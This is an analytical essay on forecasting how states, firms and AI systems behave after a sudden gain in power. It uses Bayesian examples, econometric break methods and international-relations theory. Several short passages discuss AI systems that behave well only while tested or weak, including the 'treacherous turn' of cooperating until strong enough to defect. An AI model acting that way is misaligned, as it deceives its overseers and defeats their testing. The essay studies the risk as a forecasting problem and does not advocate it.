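# Forecasting how an actor will behave after a large gain in power or capability

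## What a track record can show, and when it stops helping

Forecasters usually predict what a government, a company or an AI system will do from what it has done before. This works for most purposes, but it is less certain to work when the actor has recently gained a great deal of power or capability, as when a state has just built nuclear weapons, a firm's competitors can no longer catch up, or an AI system can do work its predecessors could not. The actor made its past choices when it was weaker and had fewer options and more to fear, so it is not obvious how well they predict what it will do now. Political scientists face this problem when they try to judge what a rising power intends. Economists face a version of it because an economy can change so that the equations describing it no longer fit, and AI developers do because they test a system in one setting and release it into another.

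### The basic terms

An actor's *track record* is the past choices that others have observed it make. A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a state that has just tested its first nuclear weapon will attack a neighbour in the next ten years. The state's track record consists of its own wars and crises. A base rate might be the share of earlier nuclear states that attacked a neighbour within ten years of their first test. But the state may also belong to other classes, such as military dictatorships or states with an unsettled border. The frequency of attack will differ between these classes, and the facts of the case don't determine which one to use.

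Base rates are still useful. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results of the team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters trained by the team labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. But the questions concerned events less than a year away, and most of the relevant conditions tend to stay the same over that period.

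A *structural break* is a lasting change in the conditions that produced past behaviour, so old patterns may no longer hold. The term comes from economics, where an early worry was that equations fitted to peacetime employment would fail in a war. Statistical methods for forecasting despite a break mostly rely on adapting quickly to data from after the break, and no such data exists yet for an actor that has only just become powerful.

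A *constraint* is anything that made an action impossible, burdensome or likely to bring punishment while the actor was building its record. A *disposition* is what the actor is inclined to do across situations, as distinct from what its situation makes it do. A track record reflects both, and most of the difficulty is in separating them.

### Three changes that can come together

A gain in power can change what an actor is able to do, what it can get away with, and what it wants. Each change makes the actor's past behavior a less reliable guide to its future behavior, for a different reason.

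An actor's track record can't show how it would use an ability it didn't have at the time. A state without long-range missiles has never fired one at a distant capital, but that is no evidence of restraint, because the state never had the choice.

A gain in power can also remove the threat of punishment. A company that could always have broken a promise to its customers may have kept it because they would have left otherwise. Once its competitors disappear, the company has much less to lose by breaking the promise. The forecaster has plenty of relevant choices to study, but the company made all of them under pressure to keep its word.

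A track record also helps less when the actor's aims change, as they can under a new leader, a new owner or, for an AI system, after another round of training. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme case in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, published in 1814 (English translation, Laplace 1902). A run of heads suggests that something in the coin favours heads, but "the past can shed no light upon the future" if the players change the coin at each throw.

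A gain in power often changes an actor's means, the penalties it faces and its aims at the same time. A nuclear test, for example, gives a government a new weapon and lowers the risk that anyone will invade, and it may also strengthen the officials with larger ambitions. If the government's conduct then changes, an observer will have trouble telling which of these caused it. Even showing that an actor's aims are unchanged does not make its record a reliable basis for a forecast, because an actor with the same aims can behave quite differently when it has more means and faces fewer penalties.

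### Why a long record can be worth little

How strongly a good act counts as evidence about an actor depends on how much likelier one kind of actor was to do it than another. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the other is. If the ratio is 1, the observation gives the forecaster no reason to favor either hypothesis. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* calls evidence "diagnostic" when it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and uses the example of whether war is imminent. In the procedure it describes, analysts supplied only the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence, and a computer updated the odds.

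Cooperation by a rising state is often weak evidence of its aims. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives two reasons for a state with hostile aims to cooperate while it is weak. Stronger states can punish it, and revealing its aims early might provoke them into stopping its rise. A state with friendly aims cooperates too. In the early 2000s, China had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing international order, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved in much the same way, since cooperation held off containment and kept the economy growing. Several more years of good conduct under the same conditions would not have helped them much in judging China's aims.

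### A worked example

Suppose there are only two types of actor, a restrained one and an opportunist, and that a forecaster who has not yet looked at the record thinks them equally likely. Under constraint, the restrained type complies with some rule 99% of the time. The opportunist complies 95% of the time, because it fears the penalty. The actor in question has had twenty chances to break the rule and has complied every time. (The figures are invented, but nothing in the argument depends on their being exactly these.)

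The restrained type would produce such a record with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and the opportunist with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, so from even odds, the chance that the actor is restrained rises to 2.3 / (2.3 + 1), or about 70%.

Now the constraint goes. Once free, the restrained type violates the rule 2% of the time and the opportunist 60%. The chance of a violation at the next opportunity is the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each type is:

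0.695 × 0.02 + 0.305 × 0.60 ≈ 0.20

With no record, the weights would have been a half each and the forecast 31%. A perfect record of twenty acts lowers the forecast to 20%, a far smaller drop than most people would expect.

A forecaster who only counts past cases gets a much lower chance of a violation. The classic method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each act as a draw with the same unknown probability of success. It starts with every value of that probability from zero to one equally likely, then reweights those values by how well they fit what happened. After *n* successes in a row, the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For twenty compliant acts that is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5% chance of a violation. The forecast from the two types is more than four times as high, based on the same twenty observations.

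Laplace knew that the rule of succession ignores the mechanism behind the events it counts. He applied it to five thousand years of sunrises and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to 1, but immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. He also made forecasts by weighing hypotheses about the mechanism. In one of his examples, an urn holds two balls, each white or black, and someone draws a ball twice, replacing it each time, and gets white both times. Either both balls are white or only one is. Laplace weighs these two hypotheses and gets a 9/10 chance that the next draw is white, whereas the rule of succession would give 3/4. Knowing the mechanism made him more confident than counting would have, but it makes the forecaster less confident in the example of the restrained actor and the opportunist, because part of the mechanism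 there is a constraint that has since gone.

The counting approach is sound where its conditions hold, and similar methods are in use today. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives testers an upper bound on the chance that an AI system will fail in a way they have not yet seen, which gives them a principled way to decide when to stop testing. The bound is valid if the test tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks in actual use, or if the testers know how the two distributions differ. After a large gain in power, testers usually don't know how they differ.

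How far the record can be trusted depends on the number assigned to the opportunist's behaviour under constraint. The table varies that number and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

| How often the opportunist complies under constraint | Likelihood ratio of twenty good acts | Chance that the actor is restrained | Chance of a violation once free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 95% | 2.3 | 70% | 20% |
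| 90% | 6.7 | 87% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 71 | 99% | 2.8% |
| 50% | about 860,000 | over 99.99% | 2.0% |

Laplace's rule gives 4.5% in every row. That is too pessimistic in the bottom row. An opportunist who complied only half the time would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty tests unexposed, so the actor is almost certainly restrained, and the forecast falls to the restrained type's 2%. In the top row, the record doesn't help, however long it is. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a similar result for AI systems that can recognise a test. Under stated assumptions, good behaviour in testing is compatible with more than one underlying disposition.

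The starting odds matter too, and they matter more than the record when the likelihood ratio is small. In the earlier example of an opportunist who complies 95% of the time, twenty good acts bring the forecast to about 5% if nine actors in ten are restrained to begin with, but leave it at 48% if only one in ten is. A forecaster can only get those starting odds from outside the actor's own history, so they depend on base rates and the disputed choice of reference class.

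### Which past acts are informative

A forecaster learns most from an act when an opportunist would probably have done something else. In the example, one compliant act by an actor that is already free has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.40, or 2.45, which is slightly more than the combined ratio for all twenty acts under constraint. Someone reviewing a long record would do better to look for the few occasions when the actor could have cheated safely than to count the rest.

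Yoder also argues that other states probably already know a declining state's preferences from how it behaved at the height of its power, when it was least constrained. A rising state has no such period behind it, but its rivals can sometimes loosen the constraints on it in a limited area. An earlier paper, *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019), formally models a declining state that withdraws from one region and watches what the rising state does there. A hostile rising state would be tempted to overturn the regional order, so leaving that order alone is evidence of benign aims. The model also implies that withdrawal is most informative early, while the declining state is still strong.

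Cooperation can reveal an actor's intentions when it is risky, as it can when the actor is free not to cooperate. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other by taking risks for the sake of cooperation that untrustworthy states would refuse. But a state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour also weakens itself against all the others. Even trustworthy states may therefore hold back, so a record without such gestures is only weak evidence that a state is untrustworthy.

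Bad acts under constraint are usually more informative than good ones. Had the actor in the example broken the rule once in its twenty chances, the forecast would have been 42% instead of 20%, because the opportunist is five times as likely as the restrained type to commit any given violation. Laplace's rule, adjusted for the one failure, would have risen only to 9%. Yoder finds the same asymmetry between states. A rising power that shows it is willing to fight over an issue while it is weak will be more willing later, so its threats are easier to believe than its assurances. Some uncooperative acts are less informative, however. A friendly rising power may decline to help maintain an international order simply because a stronger state is already doing so. In the late nineteenth century, Britain found it hard to tell whether the protectionist United States was free-riding in this way or opposed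 free trade.

The calculation so far overstates the record's value in one respect, because it counts twenty acts as twenty independent pieces of evidence. An actor whose motives are uncertain can become credible by being repeatedly reliable, and *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes when such an actor then gains by exploiting its reputation. An opportunist who understands this will comply on every small occasion for the same reason, to build a reputation it can exploit later. If an actor that had complied nineteen times would always comply the twentieth time too, the twentieth act adds almost no evidence.

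### Four views

A forecaster still needs a source for the 2% and the 60%, the rates at which each type breaks the rule once it is free. If the record contains no acts taken while the actor was free, the forecaster can't estimate these rates from it.

One view is that forecasters should give the actor's own record less weight and compare it with a wider range of past cases. A second is that they should set the record aside and predict behaviour from the actor's present power and interests. A third is that character survives a gain in power, so past conduct remains a good guide if forecasters use it to judge the actor's disposition. A fourth is that an actor's restraint while weak is little evidence of how it will behave when strong. In AI safety, this is the worry about a *treacherous turn*, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough to succeed by defecting.

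They disagree partly on a question of fact, which is whether and how often large gains in power or capability change conduct. They also disagree about whether forecasters can tell in advance which actors will depart from their records, and about what works in place of the record when it fails.

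## First view: keep using the past, but discount it and compare more widely

Forecasters who hold the first view start from an actor's record even after a large gain in power, because they think people usually do worse when they discard old evidence and reason from scratch. Economists have the most detailed methods for discounting old data. They have to forecast the same quantities through wars, recessions and policy changes, and they can check the results within months.

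### Why forecasts fail

A forecasting model may leave out something important or misjudge how strongly one thing affects another. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) argues that such mistakes do little harm on their own. Most of the harm comes from a *location shift*, a sudden change in the average level of whatever the forecaster is predicting.

Their simplest model shows why. Suppose a quantity *y* has a long-run average θ and responds to two influences, each measured from its own average κ:

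y = θ + β₁(z₁ − κ₁) + β₂(z₂ − κ₂) + noise

A forecaster who doesn't know about z₂ leaves out the third term. Because that term averages zero, the omission makes her forecasts less precise but not biased, and her errors stay about as large as the model's past fit would suggest. If she instead knows the exact equation but θ changes to θ\*, her forecasts are wrong by θ\* − θ on average until she re-estimates θ. If only the βs changed, her forecasts would become less precise but remain unbiased.

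Many standard economic models are especially vulnerable to unanticipated shifts because they assume that the economy returns to an equilibrium. After a shift, they keep predicting a return to the old equilibrium. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) call such shifts "the key culprit" in forecast failure.

The same reasoning applies to actors. An observer can have the wrong theory of why a company keeps its promises and still predict its behavior well, as long as the company goes on keeping them at the same rate. The opportunist in the earlier example complied 95% of the time under constraint and 40% of the time once free. That drop is a location shift, and an observer with a perfect description of the opportunist's earlier conduct would still have failed to predict it.

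Clements and Hendry add that whether a break occurs depends on the model as well as on the world. If a model includes a term that switches on when the change happens, its coefficients can stay the same throughout. The rule "complies when it fears punishment" works this way, because it still describes the opportunist after the constraint is gone. But the forecaster must include the right term before the change happens.

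### Recovering after a shift

If forecasters can't prevent the first error, they can still avoid repeating it. One method is *intercept correction*, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. If a model predicted 2% growth and the economy shrank by 1%, the forecaster lowers the next prediction by three points. Another is *differencing*, which rewrites the model in terms of recent changes so that the old average drops out of the equation. The simplest related method is the *no-change forecast*, which sets the next value equal to the last one and is often hard to beat.

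Castle and colleagues compare these devices to insurance. The devices keep forecasts roughly right on average after a shift, but they make errors more variable in stable periods because a one-off blip feeds into the next prediction.

A test on British growth shows how much intercept correction can improve forecasts. A range of models were fitted to data from 1958 to 2007, then used to forecast annual growth one quarter ahead for the fourteen quarters from the start of 2008. A model that predicted growth from its own past values had a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 1.65 percentage points, and its forecasts were 1.13 points too high on average. Intercept correction cut the typical error to 0.98 points and the average overprediction to 0.10. The no-change forecast had a typical error of 1.61 points. The corrected model did better while still using the relationships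 estimated before the crash, so the old data had been worth keeping.

Unemployment forecasts over roughly the same period gave the opposite result. Output had fallen by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and the models built on 150 years of data forecast it adequately without correction. The best of them had a typical error of 0.79 points for 2009 to 2014, and intercept correction raised it to 1.13. The quick-adapting devices forecast better in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when the level of unemployment shifted. These test periods are short, but they suggest that a forecaster should ask which behaviours a change has affected. A gain in power might transform how a state treats its neighbours but leave its trade policy much as it was.

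A forecaster also can't tell from the first observation after a break whether it reflects a lasting shift or a measurement error, and the two call for corrections in opposite directions. If a company breaks one promise just after its main competitor fails, that may be a one-time lapse or the start of a lasting change in its behavior.

### How much of the old record to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that discarding all data from before a known break is often a mistake, because a forecast based on very few observations can be further off than one based on many slightly outdated ones.

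The simplest case is a forecaster who wants to estimate an average. She has *n₁* observations from before the break and *n₂* from after it. Each contains independent noise with variance *s²*, and the break moved the true average by *d*. If she uses only the new observations, her estimate has no bias, and its expected squared error is

s²/n₂

If she pools everything, the noise averages out over more observations, but the old ones pull the estimate away from the new average by a fraction n₁/(n₁ + n₂) of the shift. Her expected squared error is

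[n₁/(n₁ + n₂)]² d² + s²/(n₁ + n₂)

Pooling is better when this second quantity is smaller than the first. Moving the noise terms to one side leaves s²n₁/[n₂(n₁ + n₂)] there, and dividing by the squared fraction gives

d² < s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With twenty old observations, two new ones and *s* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.55, so pooling gives a smaller expected squared error whenever the shift is less than about 0.74. For a shift of 0.5, the error is 0.25 with pooling and 0.50 without. For a shift of 1, it is 0.87 with pooling and still 0.50 without, so the forecaster should drop the old data. The threshold falls as new observations arrive, from 1.02 with one new observation to 0.5 with five.

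Pesaran and Timmermann prove the general version for regression models. Old data are worth more when the break is small, few observations have arrived since, and the noise increased at the break. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, turn the same trade-off into a statistical test. A standard test checks for any break, while theirs checks whether the break is large enough that allowing for it improves the forecast. In a large collection of macroeconomic series, the standard test found two to three times as many breaks as theirs, and forecasts that allowed only for the breaks that passed their test were more accurate. This is good evidence for the first view, because it suggests that forecasters do better to ignore many real breaks.

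But large gains in power may produce large shifts in behavior. The opportunist's violation rate jumps from 5% to 60%. If the forecaster estimates the new rate from one free act alone, the expected squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.28 if she pools that act with the twenty earlier ones. These figures account for the different amounts of noise in the two periods. For the restrained type, whose rate only rises from 1% to 2%, pooling is much more accurate. A forecaster who doesn't know which type she faces therefore can't tell which method to use.

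A compromise is to use both sets of data but weight them differently. With a shift of 1 in the example above, putting 32% of the weight on the old average and 68% on the new one reduces the expected squared error to 0.34, better than either extreme. But the right weights depend on the size of the shift. When Pesaran and Timmermann estimated the best trade-off from simulated data, the resulting forecasts were generally slightly worse than those that used only the data after the estimated break, because the date and size of the break could not be estimated accurately enough.

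### Windows, discounting and averaging

Several methods don't require the forecaster to locate the break. A *rolling window* uses only the most recent observations, say the last forty quarters, and drops the oldest each time a new one arrives. *Exponential discounting* keeps every observation but reduces its weight by a fixed proportion each period. At 5% a quarter, a fifteen-year-old observation counts for about a twentieth as much as the latest one. *Averaging across windows* makes a separate forecast from every possible starting date, using the data from that date to the present, and takes the mean. Recent observations appear in more of the windows, so they get more weight without anyone choosing a cut-off.

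Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations suggest that averaging works better than discarding the data from before a break when the break is small, but worse when it is larger. In one set-up, the break came after 75 of 100 observations. With a small break, averaging cut the mean squared error to 79% of the error from using the whole sample, while estimating the break date and discarding everything earlier cut it to 86%. With a larger break, averaging cut it to 56% and discarding cut it to 40%.

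*Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010), a broader comparison published by the Bank of England, set these methods against *monitoring*, in which the forecaster tests for a break every period and reacts only on finding one. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) explains why monitoring needs a special procedure. Ordinary tests assume that the last 5% to 15% of the sample has no breaks, so they cannot find a very recent one, and repeating a test often enough eventually produces a false alarm. The monitoring procedure keeps a running total of forecast errors and signals a break when the total passes a limit that allows for the repeated testing. After an alarm, the forecaster waits for some new data, then gradually shifts weight from a model of the whole sample to a model of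 the period since the alarm.

The first test used artificial data with a single break, with 500 series generated for each setting. When the break changed how strongly each value depended on the previous one, the errors from monitoring were 92% to 100% as large as those from a model that ignored the break. The errors from averaging were 67% to 102% as large. Fast discounting cut errors to as little as 41% of that model's after the largest breaks, but its errors were up to 27% larger than the model's when there was little or no break.

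They then applied the methods to 94 British and 97 American economic series. The table shows each method's average error relative to a model fitted to the whole sample, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging across windows | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Slow discounting (5% a quarter) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
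| Rolling window of 40 quarters | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Monitoring, 40-quarter changeover | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fast discounting (10–30% a quarter) | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

Averaging did best in Britain, where a third of the series contained breaks, but even there it significantly outperformed the simple model on only 17 series in the first period and 22 in the second. In the United States, where only six series had identifiable breaks, there was less to gain. Fast discounting was risky, and on one American series its error was almost sixteen times that of the simple model.

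Eklund and colleagues conclude that averaging is a useful default. Forecasters who are tempted to treat each new development as the start of an era can learn more from the results for fast discounting. Discounting the past quickly makes forecasts much more accurate after a large break but considerably less accurate the rest of the time, so it suits only a forecaster who has strong independent grounds for thinking that a large break has occurred.

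### Learning from earlier breaks

All these methods rely on data from after a break to learn about it. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) try to learn about breaks that haven't happened yet. They use the past breaks in a series as evidence of how large such breaks tend to be and how often they occur.

One forecasting method divides the history of a series into regimes, the stretches between breaks. Each regime has its own settings, including the level the series tends towards, how slowly it moves and how noisy it is. The method treats the settings of all regimes as draws from one common distribution and estimates that distribution from the regimes seen so far. To forecast some months ahead, it calculates the chance that the current regime will have ended by then. It then combines a forecast that assumes the regime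 continues with forecasts that draw new settings from the common distribution, weighting each by its probability. Longer-range forecasts rely more on the common distribution.

The old regimes are a good guide to the next one if their settings are similar to each other. If the settings vary widely, the method gives a wide range of outcomes, which at least reflects the real uncertainty.

The test used American Treasury bill rates, the interest the US government pays on short-term borrowing. The model detected six breaks in monthly data from 1947 to 1997 and was then used to forecast the next sixty months. Its typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole sample, 2.00 for a five-year rolling window and 2.04 for exponential discounting. The advantage was clearest in 2001 and 2002, after rates had fallen sharply. In those years, the actual rate was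 far out in the tails of the predicted range two-thirds of the time when the model allowed no new breaks, and never when it allowed them.

The improvement is large, but it comes from one series, and all sixty forecasts start from the same date. In effect the test contains one major surprise, which the method handled well.

### From one actor to many

Treasury bill rates had been through six breaks before the test began, but few actors make more than one very large gain in power, so an actor's own history usually contains no earlier break to learn from. The natural substitute is other actors that made a similar gain. A forecaster would compare how each behaved before and after, treat the changes as draws from a common distribution, and apply that distribution to the new case.

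Comparing more widely could supply two figures missing from the worked example of the restrained actor and the opportunist, the share of actors of each type and the rate at which each type breaks rules once free to do so. It also guards against judging every newly powerful actor by the most vivid precedent.

The trade-off here is like the one between old and new data. Suppose actors' conduct changes by *D* on average after a gain in power, with a standard deviation of *v* between actors, and a forecaster has observed *k* earlier cases. If she leaves the new actor's record as it is, her expected squared error is D² + v². If she adjusts it by the average change she has observed, the error is v² + v²/k, because she must estimate *D* from only *k* cases. Adjustment therefore helps when *D* is larger than v/√k.

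In an invented example, four firms came to dominate their markets, and their yearly price rises then changed by +2, +1, 0 and −1 percentage points. The average change is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so v/√k is about 0.65, and the forecaster should leave her central forecast for a fifth firm unadjusted. She should still widen the range around it considerably, because the four firms differed so much. The fifth firm's steady record alone would have given her no reason to do so.

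### Which class, and how many cases

The first view is weakest in its choice of reference class, because the quality of the comparison depends on that choice. This is the *reference-class problem*. It arose earlier with the new nuclear state, which belonged to several classes with different rates of attack.

Suppose we want to forecast whether a newly dominant software company will break a promise about its customers' privacy within five years. Of twenty companies that became dominant, twelve broke such a promise (these figures are also invented). Of fifteen software companies still run by their founders, three did. The new company belongs to both groups, but only two of the earlier companies do, and one of those broke its promise. The forecast is 60% based on the first group, 20% based on the second, and 50% based on the two companies in both.

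Choosing a reference class is similar to choosing how long a window of past data to use. A broad class may include cases that aren't comparable, while a narrow one leaves too few to support an estimate. Economists can test a window length against hundreds of later outcomes. People forecasting how newly powerful actors will behave usually can't test their choice of class this way, so two careful forecasters may disagree about it indefinitely, and either may have picked the class that gives the answer they expected.

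Averaging across several reference classes is sensible, and the results for averaging across windows give it some support. But every window in those studies ended at the present, so after a break each one included at least some data from the new regime. A set of reference classes may include no actor in the new actor's position, and averaging can't make up for that missing data.

The number of past cases is usually small. For example, about ten states have acquired nuclear weapons. If two of ten actors did something after gaining power, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will at 25%, with a 95% range of 6% to 52%. Twenty out of a hundred would narrow the range to roughly 13% to 29%. Even the wider range is too narrow if the cases are not independent, as is often the case, because later actors watch what happened to earlier ones and may face the same rivals. The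 past cases also leave out actors whose rivals stopped them before they completed the gain, and these may have been the ones that looked most dangerous.

A further problem arises when the new gain is larger than any before it. The hierarchical method assumes that the next regime comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If an actor gains ten times as much power as any other member of its class has gained, the forecaster has to extrapolate from the effects of smaller gains.

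### Day one

On the day an actor gains its power, *n₂* is zero. The pooling formula then gives an infinite threshold, but only because there are no new data to compare with the old, however bad the old data are. Rolling windows and discounting have no new data to use either. Clements and Hendry claim only that some models cope better with breaks "at least after the break has occurred".

Castle and colleagues list the conditions for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, and information about it must exist and reach the forecaster in time. The model must already include that information, the forecaster needs a workable way to choose the right model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. They think accurate forecasts of breaks will often be impossible.

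People who forecast an actor's behaviour have one advantage over economists, which is that they often know when the break happened. A nuclear test or the collapse of a competitor is a public event, and Pesaran and Timmermann found that knowing the date of a break can be valuable even without knowing its size. But these forecasters don't know how much the actor's conduct has changed or in which direction, and they may wait a long time to find out. British growth figures came out every quarter, so a forecaster in 2008 could correct her model within months. A state may have only a few chances in a decade to attack a neighbour safely. If it attacks at the first one, correcting the model afterwards is too late, and only a forecast made from other actors' histories could have helped.

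## Second view: work out behaviour afresh from power and interests

Forecasters who hold the second view start from what the actor wants, what it can now do and the downsides of each option, and work out which option serves it best. They do not need data from after the gain in power, and they use the past record only where it helps them estimate one of these factors.

### Patterns that depend on the old conditions

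The best-known argument for working out behaviour afresh comes from economics. By the early 1970s, large statistical models forecast the economy well a few quarters ahead, and economists also used them to compare untried policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that success at short-term forecasting gave no reason to trust these comparisons. The models' equations describe how households and firms behave, which depends partly on what they expect. A new policy changes what it makes sense to expect, so it also changes the equations. This argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, would apply even if economists had measured the old equations perfectly.

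One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Economists had estimated how firms respond to such credits by treating every tax change as permanent. But a government fighting a recession offers the credit only briefly, so that firms will bring their purchases forward. Firms that buy in that period get a discount on machines that will be worth full price again when the credit ends. Lucas calculated that if the credit is absent for five years on average and then available for one, its effect on the amount of machinery firms want is about 4.5 times what the standard method implies. For a credit that comes often and never lasts, the effect is about 7 times as large as the method implies. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought slower adjustment would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat.

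Lucas also used inflation as an example. In past data, higher inflation went with higher output, which seemed to show that a country could raise output by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, the two rise together because sellers who see their own prices rise can't immediately tell whether all prices are rising. They produce more because they think their product has become more valuable. If a government uses this pattern as policy and keeps inflation permanently higher, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

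Lucas did not object to intercept correction, which he thought explained some of the forecasters' short-term success. But the drift they were correcting came partly from people adapting to new conditions, and he warned that ignoring its causes would lead to "large, unpredictable errors" over longer periods. He proposed finding the aims behind people's behaviour, such as a household's wish to keep its spending steady, and working out what people with those aims would do under a new policy.

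Lucas added that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a change only if both understand the change in the same way. People can learn a rule that the government announces and explains, but a series of improvised decisions leaves them guessing, and economists can't predict their guesses. A sudden gain in power may fail this condition too, because the actor and its observers may disagree about how much stronger it has become. Treating the government as free to pick any policy is also a problem, because its choices are responses to circumstances too. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman notes that other economists had shown that the Lucas critique applies to Lucas's own method, and proposes modelling policymakers' choices along with everyone else's.

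### The simplest version of the calculation

Suppose a state is considering whether to seize a disputed province. It would succeed with probability *p*, success is worth *B* to it, and the attempt costs *c* whether or not it succeeds. It attacks when

p × B > c

Let *B* be 100 and *c* be 30. While *p* is 0.2, the expected gain is 20, so the state does not attack. Then new weapons raise *p* to 0.5 and the expected gain to 50, and the state attacks, although its aims have not changed. If the state had been peaceful for forty years before this, Laplace's rule of succession would have put the chance of an attack in the next year at 2.4%.

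Power can also change the other two terms. If the new weapons deter outsiders from punishing the state, *c* might fall from 30 to 15, and the state would attack even with *p* still at 0.2. But *B* counts only what the state would gain beyond what it could get without attacking. If the frightened neighbour hands over half the province, an attack can win only the other half, worth 50. With *p* at 0.5, the expected gain falls to 25, below the cost of 30, and the state holds back again. So the calculation doesn't always predict that a stronger actor will be more violent, because it may be able to get more just by demanding it.

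Suppose a second state faces the same *B* and *c* but also has an inner reluctance to attack, *k*, worth 40, perhaps because its leaders think conquest is wrong. It attacks only when *p* × *B* exceeds *c* + *k*, which is 70. When *p* is 0.2, both states hold back. When *p* is 0.5, only the first attacks. Their records from when they were weak are identical, so a forecaster can't use them to tell the two apart. If *p* rose to 0.8, the second state would attack too.

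The record does put a lower bound on *c* + *k*, because each time a state holds back, that sum must be at least as large as the expected gain it passed up. Forty refusals of an expected gain of 20 show only that the sum is at least 20, which a single refusal would also show. To predict restraint when the expected gain is 50, a forecaster would need a past case in which the state turned down at least that much.

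A forecaster can make a similar calculation for an actor with no record. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and an AI dividing a stock of resources, and asks when people would end up better off than they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up resources for two reasons. It may produce less without human labour and institutions, and people may be able to damage it if bargaining fails. Suppose that it would lose 10% of its output without people's help, that they could destroy another 5%, and that they need 20% of the resources to live as well as before. The AI's possible losses total 15%, less than the 20% people need, so it would accept no bargain that leaves them better off than before. An AI that cares about people would give up more, so its degree of care affects the outcome in much the same way as *k*.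 A forecaster can use the model to calculate how much care would be enough, but not how much a particular AI has.

### Whether leaders reason this way

The political scientist Daryl Press argues that leaders in a crisis make this kind of calculation about each other. According to his *current calculus* theory, they believe a threat if the adversary has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and pay little attention to whether the adversary carried out earlier threats.

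In *What causes credibility?*, Press (2001) tested this with British and American archives from the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down. If leaders judged by the record, they should have taken each new threat less seriously. Instead, Soviet credibility grew, as the theory predicted. British and American leaders worried constantly about their own reputations but did not use the Soviet record to judge Soviet threats.

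Press found the same pattern in Germany before the Second World War. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) argues that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed the threats once the balance had shifted towards Germany. Hitler did call his enemies "worms" in 1939 and said he had seen this at Munich, where Britain and France had agreed to let him take part of Czechoslovakia. But The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* cites Press's finding that much of the German reasoning was based on assessments of the military balance.

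This is good evidence about how leaders judged their adversaries, though some scholars who study reputation dispute it. It is much weaker evidence that the method gives accurate forecasts. German leaders dismissed the Allied threats, but Britain and France went to war over Poland. A forecast based on their concessions at Munich would have been wrong too.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders made concessions to gain time for rearmament, because they thought the balance had already moved against them by 1936 and expected to reverse it by the end of the decade. If so, this supports the second view, because Britain's restraint reflected its weakness, and an observer who knew its aims could have expected it to resist more as it rearmed. German leaders may have been right to predict Britain's behaviour from its power and interests, but misjudged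 what it wanted.

### Why a rising actor's promises fail

If behaviour depends on power, an actor that expects to become stronger will struggle to reassure others by promising to behave well later. Political scientists call this the *commitment problem*. Suppose two states share territory worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of that value, and the winner would take the rest. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 60% chance from next year on.

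By next year, the rising state could expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 a year from a war. To avoid one, the declining state would have to concede that much, leaving itself 46 a year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 90 = 63 a year. Over four years or more, the declining state therefore gets more by fighting now, even if the rising state would let it have the whole 100 this year.

Both states would prefer a permanent split of 68 for the declining state and 32 for the rising one to war. The rising state can expect only 27 a year from a war now, so it would promise to accept 32. But next year it will be able to get 54, and no court or police force can hold it to its promise. The declining state knows this and attacks first, and both end up worse off than under the deal.

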